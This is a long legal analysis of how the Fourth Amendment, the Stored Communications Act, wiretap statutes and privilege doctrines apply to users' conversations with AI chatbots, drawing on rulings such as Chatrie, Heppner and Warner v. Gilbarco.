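The argument that the police need a warrant to obtain AI chats from a company has five premises:

1. The government carries out a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.
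2. AI chats reveal at least as much about a person's private life as phone locations do.
3. Users reasonably regard their chats as their own, although a company stores them.
4. Typing something to a chatbot is not the kind of sharing that gives up constitutional protection.
5. A search normally requires a warrant.

The *Katz* test in the first premise is safe for now, since five justices reaffirmed it in *Chatrie*. Gorsuch would abandon it and ask whether the police had searched someone's "papers" or "effects". He counted Location History as Chatrie's property partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let the user review, edit, export and delete it. Chat users can do some of these things too. Alito objected that Google had given the police only a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, and that nobody owns facts. The objection is weaker for a chat because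 the police would receive the user's own sentences. A chatbot user might therefore win Gorsuch's vote as well as the other five.

There is a good case for the second premise, that chats are at least as revealing as location data. Location data may show that someone visited a clinic, while a chat may state the diagnosis. A panel of privacy lawyers, in a discussion summarized by Perkins Coie, added that chat records resemble those in *Carpenter* because they go back as far as the provider's retention policy allows and the police can get them with little effort. A trivial conversation would not weaken the argument much, since Kagan refused to make protection depend on what officers find. But a chatbot keeps only what the user chose to tell it, whereas a phone logs its owner's movements all day. Being revealing is also not enough by itself to protect a record, since *Miller* still leaves bank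 records unprotected even though, as Alito pointed out, they can now show a person's donations, doctors and nightlife.

On the third premise, a saved chat resembles the documents and emails in Kagan's list. The tenant can find it in her account, reread it and delete it. The company's model wrote half of it, but Google also created part of what its users saw, such as a timeline and travel recommendations. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that the more a user treats material as their own, the more likely courts are to protect it. The law firm, which advises technology companies and filed a brief in *Chatrie* supporting neither side, adds that *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law.

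The government's best arguments concern the fourth premise, about sharing. One is that the tenant deliberately disclosed her story, including the detail about the carpet, whereas Chatrie's phone reported his position every two minutes without his doing anything. In December 2025, three of the seven justices of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about internet searches in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*.

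In *Kurtz*, police investigating a sexual assault asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address beforehand. Google found two searches for her address, made a few hours before the attack from an IP address at Kurtz's home. The police then watched him and matched his DNA. Justice Wecht, writing for the three, reasoned that people can avoid leaving such a record by telephoning a restaurant or reading about dinosaurs in a library instead of searching online. He also relied on Google's notice that it collects user data and may give it to the police. A fourth justice agreed with the outcome but did not rule on the privacy question because she found probable cause for the warrant. Wecht's view therefore lacks a majority and does not bind Pennsylvania's courts.

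Wecht's argument about alternatives is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, decided six months later. The Court protected users of Location History, even though people could live without it more easily than without a search engine. Wecht's argument about notice has a better chance of surviving. Kagan observed that Google's prompt did not mention the police, but she did not explain what a clear warning would have changed. Courts have drawn opposite conclusions from Google's terms. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court relied on them in holding that copying a user's search history was a seizure. In *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Orin Kerr called search terms a close question under *Carpenter* and argued that terms of service should neither strengthen nor weaken constitutional rights.

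The government can also point to the company's part in the conversation. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read *Chatrie* as a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the user handed it over so that the company itself could control and use it. On the second part, a prosecutor could again argue that the company was the addressee of the tenant's message rather than its carrier. Her lawyer might answer that no person read the message, but *Smith* rejected a similar argument about automatic switching equipment.

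Her lawyer has a better reply in *Chatrie*. Google also processed its users' locations to provide services such as updates on their daily commute, and the Court did not treat that as a reason to withdraw protection. The tenant mentioned her carpet to get help with her deposit, not to inform OpenAI. But a bank customer could likewise say that he writes a cheque to pay someone, not to inform the bank. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove points out on his blog, TeachPrivacy (2026), that banks and telephones were also indispensable when the Court decided *Miller* and *Smith*. Solove expects the third-party doctrine to shrink until it rarely applies. As long as it survives, a prosecutor can argue that a chatbot company is more like the bank than Google was.

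Human review also complicates a user's privacy claim. OpenAI scans chats for signs of danger and lets some employees read them, so a prosecutor could cite *Warshak*, where the Sixth Circuit left open the possibility that a provider's monitoring could defeat a user's expectation of privacy. But email companies scan messages for spam and images of child abuse, and Kagan still listed email among the things a user may regard as private. Prosecutors will probably also quote the judge in Bradley Heppner's fraud case, who wrote in February 2026 that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public AI platform, according to Jones Day (2026). That ruling, however, concerned attorney-client privilege and came before *Chatrie*.

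The fifth premise is sound as a general rule, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. It applies only to the government, so the Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict a company's reviewers if they read a threat and report it to the police on their own initiative. A warrant also gives only modest protection. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and spent a median of three minutes on each.

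A lower court that follows Kagan's reasoning will probably require a warrant for the text of a chat. The government's best argument against requiring one is that the company was a party to the conversation. Users have a weaker case for protecting billing details, login times and similar account information, which resemble the records in *Miller* and *Smith* and are kept mainly for the company's own business.

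### How the police get chats now

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* on May 5, 2026, eight weeks before the *Chatrie* decision. It found that no federal court seemed yet to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. It suggested that the answer might depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine, and that *Chatrie* might clarify those limits. The decision did so in the user's favour, but no federal court seems to have ruled on chats themselves since.

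One reason is that the police often find the chats on a suspect's phone. Under *Riley*, they need a warrant to search the phone unless the owner consents. According to TechSpot, Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri State University student accused of damaging 17 cars, let officers look through his phone, where they found messages he had sent to ChatGPT shortly after the damage. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Washington Post that most people agree to such searches. The Congressional Research Service also lists investigations of arson, fraud and child exploitation in which the authorities sought or used chat histories. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire.

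Police may already be getting warrants under federal statute when they seek chats from a company. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for both sides of a chat. If the police have a warrant, a judge can often uphold it, or admit the evidence under the good-faith exception, without deciding whether the Constitution required one. The constitutional question is most likely to reach an appeals court in a case where investigators used only a subpoena, or where a court has held that the statute does not cover chatbots.

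Government requests for AI users' data could rise quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Searching for everyone who typed a prompt

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, which Best Lawyers says was unsealed in Maine in the autumn of 2025, sought to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts and the replies. Investigators were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse websites, whom they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some of its replies. One of his prompts asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to supply the account's identifying details and session histories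 for April 2025, and OpenAI returned a spreadsheet.

In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It covered one account that had sent a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies, so it was unlikely to identify the wrong person. The police also had evidence connecting that person to the websites before they went to OpenAI. She is concerned about a broader "reverse prompt warrant", which would require a company to identify every user who had typed particular text.

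Suppose the police suspect that someone in their county has poisoned a relative with antifreeze, and they demand that a chatbot company name every local user who asked about antifreeze's effects that month. The list might include the poisoner, but also dog owners, mechanics, crime novelists and parents of toddlers. Before the search, the police would have had no reason to suspect any of them individually.

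*Chatrie* makes it more likely that such a demand counts as a search, but the justices did not decide when a warrant can authorize one. Laperruque and Ringrose describe three possible standards. The strictest would require probable cause to believe that everyone whose data the police obtain committed the crime, which would rule out nearly all reverse searches. Another, which Justice Kavanaugh suggested at oral argument, would require only that each person could probably provide evidence, even just as a witness. People standing near a robbery might meet that standard, but someone who asked about antifreeze at home probably witnessed nothing. Under the third, courts would weigh the size of the area, the length of time and the degree of judicial supervision in each case.

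Some judges already take a strict view of reverse searches. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. In August 2026 Cushing reported in *3rd party doctrine*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that a second federal judge in Mississippi had rejected warrants for the records of every phone that connected to particular cell towers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, expects reverse searches to spread to chatbots. He argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize them and that they probably violate the Constitution.

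Google made the geofence warrants it received useless by moving its location records onto users' devices. Most chatbot companies could not fully copy this, because their computers have to process a prompt to answer it, though they could delete it sooner. OpenAI's policy also requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, and Pfefferkorn asks how the company will apply that rule when a prompt matches several accounts. A search for exact words worked for the prompt about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but people ask about antifreeze in hundreds of ways. To find all of those questions, the company would have to run software over every user's conversations and decide which were close enough in meaning.

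## Whether a chat with a machine is an "electronic communication"

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 may require the police to get a warrant for a chat, even if the Fourth Amendment doesn't. The Act also restricts what a company may disclose voluntarily, or to a private party such as the tenant's landlord. But its rules on stored messages apply only to two types of provider, which Congress defined when people reached distant computers by telephone line. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot company is either type.

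### Email in 1986

Before 1986, federal law protected telephone calls much better than data. The Wiretap Act of 1968 covered only "aural" interception, the capture of sounds, so it largely left out email. *Miller* and *Smith* suggested that the Constitution might not protect messages stored on a company's computer either. Senator Patrick Leahy called the existing law "hopelessly out of date", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. In 1986, Congress extended the Wiretap Act to data in transit and added the Stored Communications Act (SCA) for messages in storage.

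The SCA covers two types of provider. An *electronic communication service* lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A *remote computing service* provides computer storage or processing to the public. In 1986, a typical customer of a remote computing service was a business without its own mainframe, which might send its employment records over a telephone line and receive its processed payroll in return.

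Email users at the time dialled up, downloaded their messages and read them on their own machines, so providers usually held a message only briefly. The SCA requires a warrant for the contents of a message in "electronic storage", which covers messages stored temporarily on the way to the recipient and copies the provider keeps as backups. After 180 days, the government can instead use a subpoena, or a court order based on less than probable cause, if it eventually notifies the customer. A House committee explained that most email systems kept copies for only a few months, and it considered anything older closer to an ordinary business record. The weaker rule applies from the first day to material that a remote computing service stores or processes for a customer.

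The Act also separates *contents* from *records*. Contents include any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". Records are other information about the message or the customer. The police can get a customer's name, address, payment details and length of service with a subpoena, and most other records with a court order. The division suited the telephone company of 1986, which kept a list of each customer's calls but didn't record them.

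### After dial-up

Users then stopped downloading their mail. In *United States v. Weaver* (2009), prosecutors wanted messages that a Hotmail user had already opened. A federal court in Illinois reasoned that Hotmail users normally left their messages on Microsoft's server, so those messages were not backups. It treated Microsoft as a remote computing service and held that a subpoena was enough. The Ninth Circuit had taken a broader view of backups in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), holding that when users downloaded their messages through an email program at work, the copies left on the server could count as backups. If both decisions are right, someone who downloads her email has more protection than someone who reads the same message in a browser.

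The 180-day rule meets the test for a sticky analogy. Congress compared email older than 180 days to a business record because providers rarely kept messages that long. Investigators still relied on that comparison to obtain Steven Warshak's emails, years after providers had begun to keep everything.

Lawmakers thought the statute would need an update after one decade, or perhaps two, according to Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado's *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (Brookings, 2026). Members have introduced bills to update it in every Congress for the past 15 years.

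The best known of these, the Email Privacy Act, would require a warrant for contents of any age. The Securities and Exchange Commission objected because it cannot apply for warrants and wanted to keep using subpoenas. The House nevertheless passed the bill 419–0 in April 2016. In the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator John Cornyn proposed an amendment that would let the FBI obtain some internet records without a court order, and the sponsors withdrew the bill rather than accept it. The House passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. Reform had also become less urgent because, after *Warshak*, the largest email providers were already insisting on warrants. The unanimous House vote was a poor predictor of reform, since the law had still not changed ten years later.

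Representatives Suzan DelBene and Warren Davidson introduced the current version, the U.S. Congress' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), on May 22. It would delete the 180-day rule and require a warrant for contents held by either type of provider. Ron Wyden, a sponsor in the Senate, complained in a statement from the Office of Representative Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026), that only a single appeals court decision now keeps the government out of everyone's old email. The bill does not mention AI and keeps the 1986 definitions of the two provider types, so it would not protect chats if chatbot companies turned out to be neither type.

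Another bill deals with AI directly. In *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), the Office of Senator Mike Lee explains that federal agents would need a warrant to make a company hand over "search query records", which include instructions to AI assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and the assistants' answers. The version before the U.S. Congress also creates a wider category, the "online service provider", which includes the websites and apps that Section 230 covers. A chat would then have the same protection as a web search, and nobody would need to decide which 1986 category the company belongs to. But these changes would restrict only federal agencies, so they would not stop a city detective investigating the tenant's refrigerator. Either bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

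### A message with no recipient

The 1986 Act defines an electronic communication as "any transfer" of writing, images, sounds, data and the like by wire or similar means. The definition does not mention a recipient, and Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that none is necessary. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years. They point out that Congress knew in 1986 that customers uploaded data, such as payroll data, for later use or for a computer to process, with no other person receiving it. On their reading, a prompt is the contents of a communication for the same reason that this data was.

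Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds an argument from cases about websites. A browser sends data to a server, which sends data back without any human taking part. Courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have disagreed more about which parts of an exchange count as contents, but have included search queries and text typed into online forms. Pfefferkorn considers the model's reply to be contents as well.

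The text supports all three writers on this point. The tenant's question about her deposit travelled by wire to OpenAI's computers, and the answer travelled back, so each was a "transfer" of writing. Both also had a meaning, which is all the definition of contents requires.

It is harder to show that OpenAI is a covered provider, because a company does not become one just by receiving messages. In *In re JetBlue Airways* (2005), passengers sued the airline for giving their booking data to a contractor. A federal court in New York held that JetBlue was neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service, even though customers had sent it data through its website. The website cases therefore help show that a prompt is a communication, but not that the SCA restricts the company that receives it.

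OpenAI can distinguish itself from JetBlue because the airline used computers to sell flights, while OpenAI sells computer processing, as remote computing services did in 1986. ChatGPT also stores the results. Privacy lawyers in a discussion summarized by Perkins Coie thought that many chatbot companies are probably both electronic communication services and remote computing services.

However, the SCA protects material at a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing. The ban on disclosure also applies only if the company is not authorized to access the contents to provide other services. The Congressional Research Service found little case law on this condition, but suggested that a company allowed to read messages for advertising would not meet it. A court could treat training OpenAI's models on users' conversations as part of the processing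 or as a separate purpose. A business whose contract forbids such training therefore has a stronger claim to protection than a tenant who never opted out.

A California appeals court read the condition strictly in July 2024. A murder defendant had subpoenaed Snap and Meta for a victim's messages, and the companies replied that the SCA forbade them to comply. The court held that the Act did not protect the messages, because the companies' terms let them access users' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding. The case went to the California Supreme Court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief arguing that the SCA still applies when a company can access messages for legitimate business reasons (*Snap Inc. v. Superior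 Court of San Diego County*, 2025). The Chamber still listed the case as pending in July 2026. If other courts adopted the appeals court's reasoning, most consumer chatbots would probably fall outside the Act.

A prosecutor could also revive the argument that OpenAI was the addressee of the tenant's message. The SCA lets a provider disclose contents with the consent of "an addressee or intended recipient", so OpenAI could then arguably consent to the disclosure itself. Pell and Salgado's reading avoids this result only if a court accepts that OpenAI is not the prompt's addressee but processes it on the user's behalf, as a payroll company processes a customer's data.

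Even if the SCA does cover a chatbot company, its text does not always require a warrant:

| How a court classifies the company and the material | What the text of the SCA requires |
|---|---|
| Electronic communication service; contents in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Electronic communication service; contents in "electronic storage" for longer | A subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer, or a warrant |
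| Remote computing service; contents of any age | A subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer, or a warrant |
| Either type; name, address and payment details | A subpoena |
| Neither type | Nothing |

Pfefferkorn concludes that investigators must get a warrant for prompts and replies. The statute's text requires one only in the first row of the table, and a saved chat may not belong in that row. Like the messages in *Weaver*, it is usually the user's main copy, and OpenAI is not keeping it as a backup of anything else. For chats outside that row, her conclusion depends on the Fourth Amendment, as interpreted in *Warshak* and now *Chatrie*. Pell and Salgado evidently recognize this limit in the statute, since they propose replacing all the rules on contents with a single warrant requirement.

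Investigators have been getting warrants anyway. The affidavit for the warrant for the ChatGPT user who asked about Sherlock Holmes cited the SCA's provisions on both types of provider. Pfefferkorn reads this as the federal government conceding that the Act covers OpenAI, though she allows that an agent in Maine may have just reused a template for email warrants. She describes a later example in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026). In a stalking investigation, the FBI found visits to the chatbot Grok in a suspect's laptop browser history and obtained the suspect's prompts from xAI, Grok's maker, with a warrant that remains sealed.

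OpenAI's policy is to disclose content to the police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI asks for "appropriate legal process", which it says may be a subpoena. The first full ruling on whether the SCA covers chatbots may come from a civil case, because neither side has much reason to raise the question when investigators have a warrant.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

OpenAI relied on the SCA in one such case in autumn 2026. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. The company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep her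 chat logs sealed.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused to seal the logs, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered them released on December 8, except for narrow redactions such as advice on making weapons. American courts presume that the public may see what the parties file, so OpenAI needed specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and Corley found that it had none. The press had already published many of the messages, and the British Columbia government opposed sealing them.

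OpenAI had also cited the SCA. Corley replied that the company had not shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT", as quoted by Lee (2026) in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*. OpenAI failed to meet its burden of persuading her, but she did not hold that the Act does not apply. Another company with a fuller argument, or OpenAI in a later case, could still succeed before her. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that she also found no proof that the Act covered the second account. That point may be specific to this case, since someone who evades a ban might not count as a "subscriber or customer".

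The setting was also unusual, because the SCA restricts what providers disclose, whereas Corley had to decide whether the public could read material already before her court. Her order is weak evidence of how an appeals court would rule, but it suggests that trial judges will not simply assume that the Act covers chatbots.

Coverage matters in civil cases because the SCA has no exception that lets a provider hand over contents in response to an ordinary civil subpoena. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) accordingly treats the Act as a limit on subpoenas to chatbot companies. If the Act covers OpenAI, the landlord's lawyer has to demand the chat from the tenant. If it doesn't, he can subpoena OpenAI directly, which would help if she had deleted the chat from her account and the company still had a copy.

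### Party, tool or eavesdropper

Wiretap law deals with messages in transit. Under federal law, a party to a conversation may generally intercept it or let someone else do so. California's 1967 wiretap statute is stricter and forbids an outsider to read a message in transit unless everyone in the conversation consents. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which helps explain why so many of the cases come from California.

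Most of these suits concern a company that supplies software to someone else's website or call centre. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a man filled in an online form for a life insurance quote while an outside firm's tool recorded what he did on the page. Other judges had compared such tools to a tape recorder in the website owner's hands, which would make the supplier an extension of the owner rather than a third party. Judge Charles Breyer thought the supplier was a third party if it was capable of using the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

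Plaintiffs soon sued over chat windows as well. In *Yockey v. Salesforce, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, users of the Rite Aid and Kaiser Permanente websites complained about Salesforce's chat software, which let a customer-service agent see a message while the customer was still typing it.

*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied Breyer's test to AI. Customers who had called Verizon, Hulu and other companies alleged that Google's software had listened in, transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the suit, because Google's terms allowed it to train its models on the calls if the company using its software agreed. Later in 2025, another judge of the same court let a similar suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant answers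 calls for Domino's restaurants. The caller had been speaking to the AI itself, yet the court accepted that ConverseNow could be an eavesdropper on a call to Domino's.

The judges ruled before hearing any evidence. Breyer's test would treat many AI suppliers as eavesdroppers, because customers' conversations are useful for improving a model. A supplier can reduce the risk by giving up the right to use those conversations, so the wording of a contract may decide whether the same software is treated as a tape recorder or an eavesdropper.

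The tenant's chat is a simpler case because she typed it directly into ChatGPT, which made OpenAI a party to the conversation rather than an eavesdropper. Judge Sidney Stein made a related distinction in a copyright case in which news publishers wanted a large sample of ChatGPT logs. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and cited a case about wiretapped calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein answered that ChatGPT's users, unlike people under a wiretap, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

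A party to a conversation can still be liable if it gives outsiders access. In a federal suit in San Diego, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff in August 2026 to dismiss all of the user's claims. The company argued that the user had agreed to its terms of use and privacy policy, in which it told her that it might disclose prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a related proposed class action, in which two other users allege that outside contractors review conversations without users' consent.

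Consent is a good defence to a wiretap claim if the user gave it in time. The Ninth Circuit held at an earlier stage of *Javier*, in a non-precedential ruling, that agreeing after the recording has started is too late. But the defence could hurt OpenAI under the SCA, because a company that may pass prompts to third parties will struggle to show that it holds them "solely" for storage or processing. OpenAI's best answer to a wiretap claim, that it was a party to the conversation, could also hurt it under that Act, which lets the addressee of a message consent to its disclosure. Lawyers who want chat logs from OpenAI will probably quote its San Diego brief.

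## Legal privilege and whether a chatbot is a third party

The Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act do not stop the landlord's lawyer from demanding the chat from the tenant herself. Her admission about the carpet is relevant to the suit, so she could refuse only by showing that attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine covers the chat. Judges began applying these doctrines to users' conversations with public chatbots in February 2026, and they disagree about whether the chatbot is a third party or a tool.

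### What each protection requires

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. A client who repeats such a communication to an outsider usually *waives*, or loses, the privilege. The privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts. If the tenant had told a lawyer about her dog, the landlord's lawyer couldn't ask what she had said to her lawyer, but he could still ask her under oath who ruined the carpet.

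*Work product* is material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), a case in which the opposing side demanded a lawyer's notes from interviews with survivors of a tugboat sinking. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) now extends it to documents prepared "by or for" a party, so a person without a lawyer can claim it too. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, although courts protect opinions and strategy more strongly than facts.

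Work product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Disclosure to any outsider can waive the privilege, but work product loses its protection only if the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one (Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues, 2026, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*).

Both differ from constitutional privacy. A diary has constitutional protection against the police but no privilege in a lawsuit. A warrant satisfies the Fourth Amendment but does not cancel privilege, so if FBI agents lawfully seize a client's letters to her lawyer, prosecutors generally still may not read them. The *Chatrie* decision on phone locations therefore did not directly change what the landlord's lawyer can demand.

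### How email and cloud storage kept their privilege

In the mid-1990s, lawyers worried that email was not confidential, because it passed through the computers of companies whose staff could read it. South Carolina's bar advised lawyers not to email client confidences unless the client had waived confidentiality or the lawyer was certain the messages would stay confidential. Iowa's ethics board wanted encryption or the client's written consent. South Carolina reversed its advice in 1997, between two and three years after giving it.

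The American Bar Association (ABA) settled the matter for most lawyers with Formal Opinion 99-413 in March 1999, about four years after the first warnings. It concluded that people could reasonably expect privacy in unencrypted email, as in post and telephone calls, even though providers had a limited ability to inspect messages. The opinion dealt with lawyers' ethical duties and did not bind courts on privilege.

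New York's legislature enacted the provision now numbered CPLR 4548 in 1998. It says that a privileged communication does not lose that status "for the sole reason that it is communicated by electronic means" or because the people needed to deliver it may have access to it. California adopted a similar rule in 2002 that also covers people involved in storing the message.

The best-known dispute over cloud storage is *Harleysville Insurance Co. v. Holding Funeral Home* (2017), in which an insurer contested a fire claim. An investigator put the insurer's entire claims file, including privileged documents, in a folder on the file-sharing service Box so that the insurer's lawyers could download it. The folder had no password, and he had earlier emailed its link to an insurance-crime bureau. The funeral home's lawyers obtained that email by subpoena, followed the link and downloaded everything.

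In February 2017, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia held that the insurer had waived its protection, comparing what it had done to leaving the file on a bench in a public square. In October, the district judge overturned the waiver ruling. The insurer had not meant to disclose the file to its opponents, and the folder's long, random address had made it very hard for a stranger to find. The reversal took less than eight months because a party can ask a district judge to review a magistrate judge's ruling while the case continues.

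The insurer's file was privileged before it reached Box, and the email rules were written for messages that a client sends to a lawyer through a company. These precedents help a client show that she kept a privilege she already had, but they are much less useful to someone who had no lawyer and typed a question to a chatbot.

### Bradley Heppner's 31 documents

In 2025, Heppner, a financial executive, used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of an investigation. He had a lawyer, but used Claude on his own initiative. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and seized, among much else, about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

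His lawyers claimed both protections. They said he had typed in information he had learned from them, created the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan rejected every argument, orally on February 10 and in a written opinion a week later.

Rakoff gave three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege. The first was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had argued that using Claude was more like using a word processor than talking to someone. He answered that using a word processor does not create a privilege either. Quoting an essay by the law professor Ira Robbins, he added that all recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship".

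Second, the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed and what Claude replied, used both for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff also remarked that users lack substantial privacy interests in such conversations, a point he took from an order in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT logs.

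Third, Rakoff found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. He called this a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said that his purpose was to talk to them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude itself. He concluded that Heppner had not, because Claude disclaims giving any. When the government asked Claude about this, it recommended a qualified attorney. This third reason is the weakest, because a person can want legal advice from a source that says it cannot provide it, and Heppner's reports on his own defence suggest that he did.

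A footnote may matter more to ordinary clients than any of these reasons. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged because it came from his lawyers, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other outsider. On this view, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot to have it explained would lose the privilege in what she pasted.

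The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. The lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them. Heppner also cited a criminal procedure rule that exempts a defendant's own documents from pretrial discovery. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because the government had seized the documents with a warrant and never requested them in discovery.

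### If a lawyer tells the client to use it

Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, the chatbot "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional who acts as a lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended privilege to a client's conversations with an accountant who worked for the client's lawyers. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client.

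The remark is dictum, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. If Anthropic's privacy policy made his exchanges non-confidential, a lawyer's instruction would not have changed the policy. A client who relies on the remark is therefore safer with a service whose contract promises confidentiality. In *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research*, an article for the ABA's litigation section, Del Pizzo and Singh (2026) advise lawyers to use only business versions of AI tools that also prohibit training on users' inputs. They consider the ruling narrow and think a court could decide differently if the tool did not train on those inputs.

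Mukhi and colleagues point out that Rakoff knew little about how confidential Heppner's chats were. In his opinion, Rakoff did not address how prominently Anthropic displayed its terms, whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether any employee would ever have read the chats. A judge with better evidence on these points could reach a different conclusion about the same product.

### Work product after *Heppner*

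On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) protected a user's AI materials in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to research legal questions and draft her filings. The employer demanded her queries and the replies. Patti held that these were work product because they showed her own thinking about the case. He rejected the argument that she had waived the protection by sharing that thinking with ChatGPT, since AI programs "are tools, not persons", even if administrators are somewhere in the background. He thought the employer's theory would destroy work-product protection for almost anyone who drafts with modern software. According to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*, he did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied.

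Six weeks later in Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell agreed with Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was using AI to review evidence in an employment case. The judge protected his prompts and the replies but made him name the AI tool, so that the company could check whether its confidential documents were safe there. She conceded that using AI "technically 'discloses'" information to a third party, but thought an adversary was very unlikely to get it without a court order. EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026) shows that she supported this with *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's decision on phone-location records. Rakoff had also taken a remark about privacy from another area of law. Constitutional rulings do not control privilege, but lawyers will probably cite *Chatrie* in these disputes as well.

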